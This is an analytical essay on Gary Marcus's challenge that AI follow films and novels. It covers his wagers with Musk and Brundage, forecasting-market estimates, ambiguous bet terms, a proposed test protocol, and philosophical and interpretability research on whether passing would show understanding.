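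Musk didn't take up later offers either. In April 2024, he predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against it, and he writes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million within moments. Raj (2026) reports in *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027* that on 31 August 2026, Musk predicted AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet him another million and again heard nothing.

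### The forecasting questions

Marcus and Ernest Davis had written an earlier version of the five conditions for someone working with Metaculus, a website that collects and combines people's forecasts. Metaculus then ran questions on them, and its administrators decide the outcomes. In Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*, forecasters estimate the chance that AI will do this before 2030. Matthew Barnett wrote the question. The estimates in late 2024 were:

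| What would happen before 2030 | October 2024 (per cent) | December 2024 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| AI can watch a film and say accurately what is going on | 99 | 99 |
| AI can read a novel and reliably answer questions about it | 99 | 99 |
| AI achieves more than two of Marcus's five | 96 | 96 |
| AI can convert arbitrary proofs into a checkable form | 83 | 90 |

About 400 people had forecast on the novel question. They gave AI a better chance of achieving three of the five tasks than of converting proofs. This makes sense if they thought AI was nearly certain to manage the film and the novel, because it would then need only one of the other three, and it might manage code or cooking even if it failed at proofs. The title of the three-of-five question leaves out the single-system rule, so a "yes" might not have won Musk the wager.

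A forecast of 99 per cent depends on both how good the forecaster expects AI to become and how strictly they expect it to be judged. On Manifold, where people trade on forecasts mostly with play money, the user who wrote the question judges the result. The user vluzko opened *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, quoted Marcus's second condition, and said that vluzko, not Marcus, would be the judge. vluzko found Marcus's "in 2029" ambiguous, so set the deadline at the end of that year. Traders put the chance at 96 per cent in April 2025.

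Traders' questions clarified the terms. One trader expected a chatbot to succeed by learning from study guides to *Macbeth*. In reply, vluzko promised to choose a novel published after the model's training, put the whole text in the prompt, and ask questions about it. Another exchange established that the machine would have to answer questions rather than write an essay. But vluzko did not specify the number of questions or a pass mark.

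Traders also ran their own small tests. One used a short story in which a man passes a mental hospital every morning and hears the patients chanting "10, 10, 10". He looks through a hole in the fence, somebody pokes him in the eye with a stick, and the chant changes to "11, 11, 11". An early version of ChatGPT treated the numbers as random. In 2025, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, explained that the patients were counting the people they had poked. A single riddle is weak evidence of how well a model understands novels, but the improvement helps explain why traders stayed confident.

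All of these questions were still open when the forecasts were made. Resolving them would not settle the bet Marcus offered, since he never agreed to let either site judge it.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Brundage wins his bet with Marcus if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They kept four of the five tasks from 2022 and dropped cooking, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in robots. The other six are to write biographies and obituaries without invented facts, learn almost any new video game within hours, write legal briefs without invented cases, write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, and make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

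| | 2022 offer to Musk | 2024 bet with Brundage |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2029 | End of 2027 |
| AI must do | 3 of 5 tasks | 8 of 10 tasks |
| Systems | One, by the 2024 clarification | Not ten separate ones, though some tailoring is allowed |
| Who decides | Left open | A panel that both sides agree on |
| Cost limit | None | About $1 million of computing and 10 person-weeks of work per task |
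| Film | Say accurately what is going on | Also follow twists, know when to laugh, and summarise without spoilers or inventions |
| Stake | $100,000, later $500,000 | $2,000 from Marcus against $20,000 from Brundage |

Both men pledged to donate their share to charity whoever wins, so the winner effectively chooses where $22,000 goes. Brundage supplies $20,000, so the bet is worthwhile for him only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least 20/22, or about 91 per cent. If the ten tasks were independent and equally hard, AI would need about an 89 per cent chance of completing each to make him 91 per cent likely to win. Marcus and Brundage warned readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

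Forecasters thought Brundage had taken a bad bet. In January 2025, 54 people answering Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance of winning at 17 per cent. Some readers of the announcement blamed the choice of tasks. One argued that work worthy of a Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel would show far more than human-level intelligence, since very few people can do any of it, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

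The film and novel conditions matter less in the 2024 bet than in the offer to Musk, where passing both would provide two of the three successes needed. Brundage would still lose the 2024 bet if a machine passed both but AI failed to write a great book, a great screenplay and a great scientific paper. If it failed both, he would need AI to meet all eight of the other conditions.

Both men left a lot to the panel of judges, who can consult anyone and take months to decide. The judges are meant to decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, so a machine shouldn't fail a task just because nobody had a commercial reason to build a system for it. A judge could therefore find that AI passes the film test even if nobody has run it.

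The proofs condition is the exception because it has a numerical threshold. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Davis helped narrow it. The AI program would receive 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and have to convert all 20 correctly. The proofs may rely only on results already in formal libraries or traceable to them with limited extra reading. Marcus and Brundage did not set a comparable test for the film.

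### The dispute over what AI has achieved

In 2025, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks on the list by the end of that year, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. A review of forecasts, *2025 in AI predictions*, judged him correct but added that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task. On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number solved "still looks to be approximately zero".

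He didn't go through the ten tasks in that post. His main reasons were that machines still make things up and can't write prize-worthy books. Making things up is a problem for the film, novel, biography and legal tasks, which all demand accuracy. But one invented detail doesn't show how often a machine fails, and the bet doesn't specify an acceptable error rate.

"Approximately zero" is hardest to defend for proofs. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus acknowledge that language models have produced correct solutions to open problems in mathematics, and AI systems now write long proofs that computers can check. Converting 20 papers chosen by somebody else is a different task, so the panel would still need to test it, but a judge could reasonably expect a leading system to do well.

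The case that AI already meets the novel condition is also fairly strong. Even a 2025 model answered about 80 per cent of a difficult set of questions about whole novels when given the books, and very few without them. Whether that is "reliable" depends on how ordinary readers would do on the same questions.

Published tests on complete films still show models well behind human viewers. People who think the machine already passes point out that software can transcribe the dialogue and any leading language model can answer questions about the transcript, but a transcript omits everything the characters do in silence. They can also point to the YouTube button that lets viewers ask Google's Gemini model about a video, which is close to what Marcus asked for in 2014. The strongest models of late 2026 may have closed much of the gap with human viewers, so the panel would have to test them.

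Brundage's forecasts were far more optimistic. In 2025, he expected AI to be clearly superhuman in most respects by, "very roughly", the end of 2027. If either his forecast or Musk's prediction of August 2026 comes true, AI should pass the film and novel tests easily, but neither is evidence that it can pass them now.

### Clauses that a judge could read two ways

The 2024 film condition is more detailed than the 2022 one, but each added phrase gives the judges something else to interpret:

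| Phrase in the 2024 film condition | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| "watch" | The machine gets still frames and a transcript. | The machine gets the moving picture and the original sound. |
| "previously unseen" | The film was not in its training data. | Neither were the trailer, the source novel or earlier films in the series. |
| "mainstream" | The film had a wide release. | Ordinary viewers can also follow it without specialist knowledge. |
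| "follow plot twists" | The machine can explain the twist afterwards. | It also believes what viewers believe before the twist. |
| "know when to laugh" | It marks moments when viewers laughed. | It can also explain why they laughed. |
| "without giving away any spoilers" | The summary hides the ending. | The summary hides every surprise after the opening. |
| "making up anything" | The summary contains no invented events. | It also attributes no motive that the film leaves unstated. |

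Some of the strict readings demand more than we expect of human viewers, many of whom have already seen the trailer. Reading "making up anything" strictly would also conflict with the rest of the condition, because explaining a character's motives usually means inferring something not stated in the film.

The ban on spoilers means a machine has to keep the plot twist out of its summary, but Marcus and Brundage also want it to answer "What was the plot twist?" The sensible solution is to ask for the summary first, as if for a friend who hasn't seen the film, and then tell the machine that the later questions come from someone who has.

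The 2022 condition has less to interpret but is much vaguer. A judge could accept a correct outline of the plot as an accurate account of "what is going on", or require the machine to explain every major conflict. Marcus followed his questions about characters and motives with "etc.", so the judge would also have to decide which unlisted questions are fair.

For the novel, the important word is "reliably", since one wrong answer in twenty could come from very good or fairly poor reading. Judges of the 2024 bet also have to interpret two other phrases. The machine has to read "new mainstream novels", so one book shouldn't be enough. It also has to go beyond the literal text "in ways that would be clear to ordinary people", which helps a judge reject a question that only a literature professor could answer but leaves open how many ordinary people need to agree.

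Some questions about films have no single right answer. One reader of the announcement had argued with friends, several of whom had seen *The Sound of Music* more than five times, about how sympathetic to the Nazis the Baroness is supposed to be. The reader also mentioned *No Country for Old Men*, which never shows whether the killer, Anton Chigurh, murders the hero's wife. Marcus replied that he wasn't a judge, but that he would accept "hard to say" followed by considerations on each side. Another reader insisted that Chigurh must have killed her because he checks the soles of his shoes as he leaves, and that a system that missed this couldn't be AGI. A judge who agreed with Marcus could therefore pass a "hard to say" answer that this second reader would fail.

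Another reader complained that the bet was open to cherry-picking, because a system might succeed once by luck. The bet's phrase "can perform" could mean that a machine has done the task once or that it does it nearly every time. The novel and code tasks include the word "reliably", but the film task doesn't. Brundage's side could argue that the omission was deliberate, and Marcus's side could reply that nobody would say a person can follow films if they manage it one time in ten.

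The bet also covers AI systems that "exist" by the deadline, but its terms don't specify whether the public must have access to them. AI companies test models internally before releasing them, so a company might have a capable system on 31 December 2027 that the judges can't use until 2028. The judges could accept that system if the company gives them access to the same version, but the company's own report of the result would be weak evidence.

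The cost limit is also ambiguous, because the million dollars could apply to running the machine on the task or to adapting the machine to it. Sending a two-hour film to a model 200 times takes about 137 million tokens, which would cost $1,370 at an assumed price of $10 per million. The limit therefore matters mainly for adaptation, where ten weeks of a programmer's time could produce software that finds scene changes, labels speakers and keeps notes. Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring but rule out a completely bespoke system, so the panel has to decide whether this software is acceptable tailoring.

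The phrase "single system" in the clarified offer to Musk raises a similar problem, because commercial products often combine several models and tools. A judge could count everything behind one interface as one system, or require the same underlying model for every task. Under the stricter rule, a language model that can't process video might still win the wager by passing the tasks on novels, code and proofs.

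### A sample protocol for the film condition

The judges could avoid most of these arguments by agreeing on a written procedure before anyone sees a result. The following version, for the 2024 bet, uses five films so that one unusually easy or hard film doesn't decide the outcome.

1. **Choose the system.** Brundage's side names one system that existed on 31 December 2027. The company that made it confirms that the version has not changed since. The system has no web access during the test.
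2. **Limit the preparation.** Anyone adapting the system keeps a record of their hours and computing costs, up to ten person-weeks and $1 million. They can practise on older films but don't learn which films are in the test.
3. **Draw the films.** The panel lists films that opened in at least 1,000 cinemas in one country during the first half of 2028. It leaves out sequels, adaptations and films about real events, then draws five at random, including two comedies and three films with a major twist. Because the system can't change or search the web, the panel can wait for lawful home copies without worrying about reviews.
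4. **Check for prior knowledge.** The system answers the questions from each film's title and cast list alone, and so do ten people who haven't seen it. If the system gets more than five questions out of 40 above those people's average, the panel replaces the film.
5. **Write the questions.** People who have watched the film write 40 questions about its characters, conflicts, motives, changes and twist. They finish the questions and the accepted answers before the system receives the film.
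6. **Test ordinary viewers.** Twenty adults who don't work in film watch each one and answer from memory, then answer again with the film available to check. If more than a quarter of them still disagree with the majority on a question, the panel treats it as ambiguous. For an ambiguous question, a marker accepts either view, or "hard to say", if the answer gives evidence from the film.
7. **Run the system once.** It receives the full film with picture and sound, without a laugh track or subtitles that label laughter. It writes a summary of 300 to 400 words for somebody who hasn't seen the film, and then answers each question separately. A refusal counts as a wrong answer. The panel allows a second run only after a technical fault, and before anyone marks the first.
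8. **Mark the questions.** Two people mark the system's answers mixed with the viewers' answers, without knowing whose they are, and a third settles disagreements. The system passes a film if it gets no more than two questions fewer than the average viewer who could check the film.
9. **Mark the summary.** The viewers list the events they would not have wanted to know in advance, and any event that more than half of them list counts as a spoiler. Three people check the summary for spoilers and invented claims, and it fails if at least two of them confirm the same one. It also fails if it leaves out the main character's goal or the central conflict.
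10. **Mark the laughter.** For the two comedies, the system lists the moments when it expects people to laugh and explains each joke. The panel compares its list with recordings of 30 people watching alone, and it passes if it matches the others at least as well as the lowest-scoring quarter of viewers do.
11. **Decide.** The system meets the condition if it passes on the questions for at least four of the five films, passes on the summary for at least four of the five, and passes on laughter. The panel publishes the films, the questions, every answer, and its reasons.

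The two-question allowance makes a good machine less likely to fail by chance. Suppose the average viewer gets 36 of the 40 questions right and the system is as good. It would get at least 36 right only about 63 per cent of the time, but at least 34 about 90 per cent of the time. The allowance would also help a slightly weaker system, which is reasonable for a condition about ordinary viewers.

Requiring two of the three markers to confirm an invented claim also protects accurate summaries from marking errors. A single marker who wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true claims would fail most flawless 20-claim summaries. Under the two-of-three rule, about 14 per cent would fail if the markers made their mistakes independently.

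Five films are still a small sample. A system able to pass the questions on half of all films would pass on at least four of five about 19 per cent of the time. If the test required eight passes out of ten films, that system would succeed about 5 per cent of the time, but the panel would need twice as many viewers. The terms don't specify who would pay the viewers, and a thorough test may cost more than the $2,000 Marcus has staked.

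The bet offered to Musk would need a shorter set of rules, because the 2022 letter doesn't mention laughter, spoilers or a cost limit. The panel could keep the choice of films, the check for prior knowledge, the viewers and the questions, and set the deadline at the end of 2029. To apply the single-system rule, the judges would test the same frozen version of the system on the novel and then on either code or proofs.

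## What a pass would show

A panel can rule that a system met the film condition without deciding whether the system understood the films. Marcus wanted a pass to mean more than that. The case for treating it as evidence of understanding has three steps:

1. People answer questions about a film or novel by building a model of its characters and events.
2. When the work is new to the machine and the questions are open-ended, only a model of that kind would produce answers as good as people's.
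3. A machine that answers as well as people do has therefore built such a model, and building one is what understanding a story consists of.

### Weak points in the argument

Research on reading supports the claim about people, but readers also rely on general expectations. Bower, Black and Turner (1979) describe how people reading a brief text about a restaurant bring to mind everything they expect to happen in one. They can then say that John, the customer, ate and received a bill, though the text mentions neither. The same answers would be right about almost any restaurant story. If John later has tomato stains on his shirt, readers can explain them only by combining what usually happens in restaurants with what happened to John, so a correct answer about the stains is better evidence of a model than a correct answer about the bill.

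In principle, a machine could pass the test without a model of the story. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. To answer questions about stories, the table would need entries for every possible story. Even if every story had only eight sentences, with a thousand possible versions of each, there would be 10²⁴ stories. A computer that wrote a billion entries a second would need about 32 million years. Nobody can build this machine, so Block's example shows only that good answers don't logically guarantee understanding.

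A more realistic worry is that a machine could answer from its experience of similar stories. In thrillers the trusted superior is often the traitor, so a machine could guess, without following the plot, that the CIA director leaked the secrets. Closed-book and question-only runs catch some of these guesses, but they miss those that rely on a few cues from the film, such as sinister music whenever the director appears. Questions about details specific to the story, such as which file he burned and who saw him do it, are harder to guess.

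How much a pass shows depends on how often a machine without a model would pass. Suppose a machine with a good model passes 90 per cent of the time, and a machine without one passes 5 per cent of the time. If we thought the two equally likely beforehand, a pass should make us about 95 per cent sure that the machine has a model. If shortcuts let a machine without a model pass half the time, a pass should make us only about 64 per cent sure.

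Whether having a model amounts to understanding is a philosophical question, and people were already arguing about it in the 1970s.

### Schank's story programs

Roger Schank's group at Yale built a program called SAM, short for Script Applier Mechanism, that answered questions about what a story left out. Schank's 1975 paper *Using Knowledge to Understand* defined a script as a fixed chain of events that normally occurs in a familiar situation. His restaurant script has a customer, a waitress, a chef and a cashier, and four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and leaving. Each action in a scene makes the next one possible.

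Wendy Lehnert, in *What Makes Sam Run?*, gave an example of a story that SAM could process. A hostess seats John and gives him a menu, a waiter comes to the table, and John orders lobster. He is served quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. The story doesn't mention him eating or paying, but SAM could answer questions about both:

| Question | SAM's answer | How the script supplied it |
|---|---|---|
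| What did John eat? | Lobster. | The script includes eating, and the story says what he ordered. |
| Did the waiter give John a menu? | No, the hostess gave John a menu. | Customers always get a menu, but who brings it varies, so SAM corrected that part. |
| Why did John pay the bill? | So he could leave. | The script lists leaving as the customer's next goal after paying. |

Lehnert gave examples of what SAM couldn't do. In one, a waiter drops John's hamburger on the floor on the way from the kitchen, and John eats it. If asked why, a person would probably say that John didn't know it had been dropped. To give that answer, a program has to recognise that dropping the food is unusual and that eating it is now surprising, then work out that John's ignorance would explain it. Lehnert said the general problems of recognising an unusual event and explaining what follows from it were far from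 resolved.

Schank gave the example of a man who wants to become chief supervisor at a plant and decides to get some arsenic. Nobody has a script for that, yet readers guess that he intends to poison someone. Schank proposed to handle such stories with "plans", general methods for reaching a goal, such as bargaining, threatening or stealing. In *Plans*, Schank and Robert Abelson conceded that nobody could write a script for every possible story. SAM might have done well on a test about ordinary restaurant meals, but it would have failed the comprehension challenge, which allows any story.

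### The Chinese room

Schank nevertheless wrote in 1978 that SAM "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. The philosopher John Searle disagreed, but not because of SAM's narrow range. His *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) describes a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying. Readers asked whether he ate it will say no, though the story leaves this out. Searle accepted that Schank's programs could give such answers. Slides from the University of Pittsburgh show SAM answering, about a similar story, that John didn't eat his hamburger because it was overdone.

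Searle then imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. Since he did everything the computer does, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

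Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. He didn't claim that machines can't think. He held that brains are machines, and that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could understand Chinese.

Many critics replied that Searle is only one component of the room, and that the whole system, including the rules and the stored symbols, might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and walk outside. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. He added that if having inputs, outputs and a program were enough, we might have to say that a stomach understands too.

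The computer scientist John McCarthy disagreed in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He compared the man to Mr Hyde and the process in his head to Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy argued that the process does, provided that certain other conditions are met. The philosopher David Cole later developed a similar reply. If the room answered Chinese and Korean questions with different memories and opinions, it would seem to contain two minds, and neither would be Searle's. We could then learn nothing about either mind from his ignorance of Chinese.

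Other critics accepted that the room doesn't understand but thought that a robot could, because a camera and limbs would connect its symbols to real hamburgers. Searle replied that the camera would only send him more symbols. On his view, watching a film gives a machine no more understanding than reading the screenplay would.

Searle's argument can't help a panel choose between two systems, because he assumes perfect answers. If he is right, no test score shows understanding, whether the program is SAM or one that can follow any film ever made. Those two programs still differ in comprehension as Paritosh and Marcus defined it. Whether or not Searle is right, a film test can measure how well a program connects the parts of a story, but it can't show whether the program understands in his sense.

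### Patterns in text

A language model learns by predicting the next token in enormous amounts of text, not from hand-written scripts, so a modern version of the sceptical view is that its answers are patterns it picked up from other people's stories.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested how far such patterns go. They gave 41 open-weight models 192 short passages like the story of Sally's marble, except that the character who leaves the object sometimes sees somebody move it. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the object's two locations as the end of a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the". Fourteen models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best model got 74.5 per cent right and the average was 56.4 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for people.

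The probabilities accounted for only part of the human pattern, but they did match one human bias. People and models both leaned more toward John being mistaken when the sentence described where he "thinks" the book is than when it described where he "looks" for it. Writers often use "thinks" when somebody is wrong, so a reader could pick up this bias from text alone. Larger models did better overall, and the biggest in this study were much smaller than today's leading systems, so the gap with people doesn't establish a limit on what models can learn from text.

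A system that learns patterns may also build a model. To predict what Anna will say when she meets Viktor, it helps to keep track of what she believes about him. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) cites an experiment with a language model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board without ever being shown one. Training on text could similarly produce a representation of a story's characters, but researchers would have to check whether it does.

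### Judging by behaviour

Some people think behaviour is the only workable standard for judging whether a machine understands, because it is how we judge one another. We accept that a student understood *Wuthering Heights* without examining her brain. Searle thought this argument missed the point, since he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. But he agreed that if a robot's behaviour were indistinguishable from a person's over a large range, it would be rational to attribute a mind to it "as long as we knew nothing more about it". He would withdraw the attribution on learning that a program explained the behaviour.

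Testers already use this kind of extra knowledge when they give less weight to a good answer because the machine saw the plot in training, even though the answer itself is no worse. So the comprehension challenge has always depended on how the machine reached its answers as well as on its behaviour. The most direct way to find out how it reached them is to look inside the machine.

### Evidence from inside models

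Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model keeps track of what characters believe. They wrote very short stories in which two characters work in a restaurant and each fills an opaque container with a different drink. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. If that character couldn't see the container being filled, the right answer is "unknown".

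The researchers mainly ran the model on two stories, copied part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as they predicted. In one experiment, the original story mentioned coffee and beer, and the correct answer was coffee. The second story listed the characters in the opposite order and used new drinks, and its correct answer was tea. Models process text in a series of layers. When the researchers copied the final token's state from a late layer of the second run into the first, the model answered "tea", as expected if that state contained the drink itself. When they copied it from a middle layer, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories.

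Prakash and colleagues had predicted this. At the middle layers, the state contains a pointer that in effect means "the drink mentioned first". That drink was tea in the second story but beer in the original. The model evidently labels characters, objects and drinks by the order in which they appear, links the labels that belong together, and retrieves the right drink when a question arrives. When a story states whether one character can see the other, a further step brings in what the observed character did.

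This is better evidence of a model of the story than a correct answer is, because a guess based on word associations would not produce "beer" on cue. But the mechanism is simple. The stories have two characters and two objects, and the text states outright who can see whom. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly, so the results don't explain its mistakes. The researchers warned against taking their findings as evidence of conscious reasoning.

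Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, investigated where models separate a character's belief from the truth. If a capable model is told that Anna believes a red cup is blue, it correctly says both what colour she thinks the cup is and what colour it really is. The researchers found that the same part of the model's internal state holds the colour in both cases, and that separate switches select Anna's view or the real one when the model processes the question. Deleting the belief switch from one model cut its correct answers about beliefs from 96 per cent to zero, and deleting the reality switch cut its correct answers about the facts from 100 per cent to 2. A model would need something like this to follow dramatic irony, but the experiments used simple sentences about colours and models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

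Other experiments found that language models represent stories only partly. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used passages like one in which David puts wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. Olmo2 13b, the best of the 41 models compared, could usually identify where the object was at the beginning and end, and who had moved it. But when the final sentence was about where the mover "thinks" the object is, the model favoured the old location, although the mover had just put the object in the new one. It also tended to name the wrong character when asked who had first put the object away. A person who made these mistakes would have lost track of the scene.

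Larger models have related problems. *Mechanist* (2026) found that GPT, Gemini and Claude models, among others, sometimes confuse a fact with somebody's belief about it. After reading that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model may answer that it is there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that leading models match people on many tests of reasoning about beliefs, but small changes to the questions can disrupt their performance. It also describes evidence that a model's internal record of other people's beliefs shifts with irrelevant changes in wording.

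Research has begun to cover more of what stories involve. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) found suggestive evidence that models use shared machinery for reasoning about beliefs and working out implied meaning, which would be relevant to irony. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) identified components that contribute to narrative processing but only partly match the categories of literary theory.

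A mismatch with human categories doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between forming concepts, tracking changing facts, and finding a compact principle that connects facts. Following a story depends heavily on tracking changing facts, and the belief experiments show models doing this on a small scale. The paper also argues that models differ from people because they run many different mechanisms in parallel. If a cruder association sometimes overrides a real mechanism for tracking beliefs, this could explain why a model that has such a mechanism still makes mistakes with the word "thinks".

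Looking inside a model can't yet replace the film test. Outsiders can do these experiments only on models whose internal states they can read and change, and to test the strongest systems they would need access from the companies that own them. Experiments on a few sentences also don't show whether a model keeps track of Viktor's loyalties through a two-hour film. A tester without inside access can run a similar experiment by changing the facts of a story, as Marcus and Davis did with the lost wallet.

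### From stories to general intelligence

A pass on many new films, with the controls against memory and guessing, would be strong evidence that a machine can follow stories in the sense that Paritosh and Marcus intended. It would be weak evidence of AGI, because a generally intelligent machine would probably pass, but so would a machine that was good at stories and poor at everything else. If each would pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass wouldn't help us tell them apart.

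The test is much broader than one on restaurant visits, but the machine only has to watch and answer. It doesn't have to act, recover from its own mistakes or learn a new skill. In his letter to Musk, Marcus quoted the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl, who argue that the mind has different parts that work in different ways, so that seeing a colour is unlike planning a holiday. He also warned that AI does well on common situations, for which there is plenty of data, and badly on rare ones. He therefore asked for success on at least three of five tasks, arguing that one or two wouldn't justify the word "general".

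The tasks on his list overlap. The film and novel tasks both depend on following a story, and the code and proof tasks both involve writing in a formal language that a computer can process. A system with these two broad abilities could therefore win the wager without doing the cooking task, which requires acting in the physical world. The later bet with Brundage includes a video-game task, which does test whether a system can act and learn a skill.

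AI systems have produced mathematical proofs but still score below ordinary viewers on published tests of film understanding, so success at expert work doesn't guarantee success at ordinary tasks. A machine that matched ordinary viewers would no longer have this weakness, but it might still have others.

### Have the goalposts moved?

People often complain that once a machine passes a test, AI sceptics decide that the test never measured intelligence and propose a harder one. Marcus's record gives this complaint some support. Between 2014 and 2024, his film test grew to cover laughter, spoilers and invented details, and became one of ten tasks, some at the level of a Nobel Prize. He also added the single-system rule to his 2022 offer two years after making it, when models had become much more capable.

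The rule is easy to defend, though, because the letter was about general intelligence, and three specialised programs don't amount to that. Nobody had accepted the offer, so no one lost a bet because of the change. Brundage agreed to the terms of the 2024 bet, but that is a separate contract and doesn't replace the earlier offer. Marcus can also reply that the original condition still stands, and that no published test shows a machine matching ordinary viewers on new feature films.

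That reply is strongest for films, but researchers have rarely tested the best models on complete films, so an untested system may already be good enough. It is weaker for novels, because a 2025 model already did well on questions about whole books. Marcus set no pass mark for "reliably", so neither he nor his critics can show whether that model passed.

Some changes to a test are also justified. When a program could answer half the questions in MovieQA without the films, researchers were right to write better questions. A change is fair if it removes a way to pass without the ability being tested, and if the person making it can describe the flaw and say what result would now count as success. The complaint is about tests that are changed only because a machine passed them. Marcus could answer most of that complaint by publishing pass marks for the film and novel tasks before anyone runs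 the strongest models on them.
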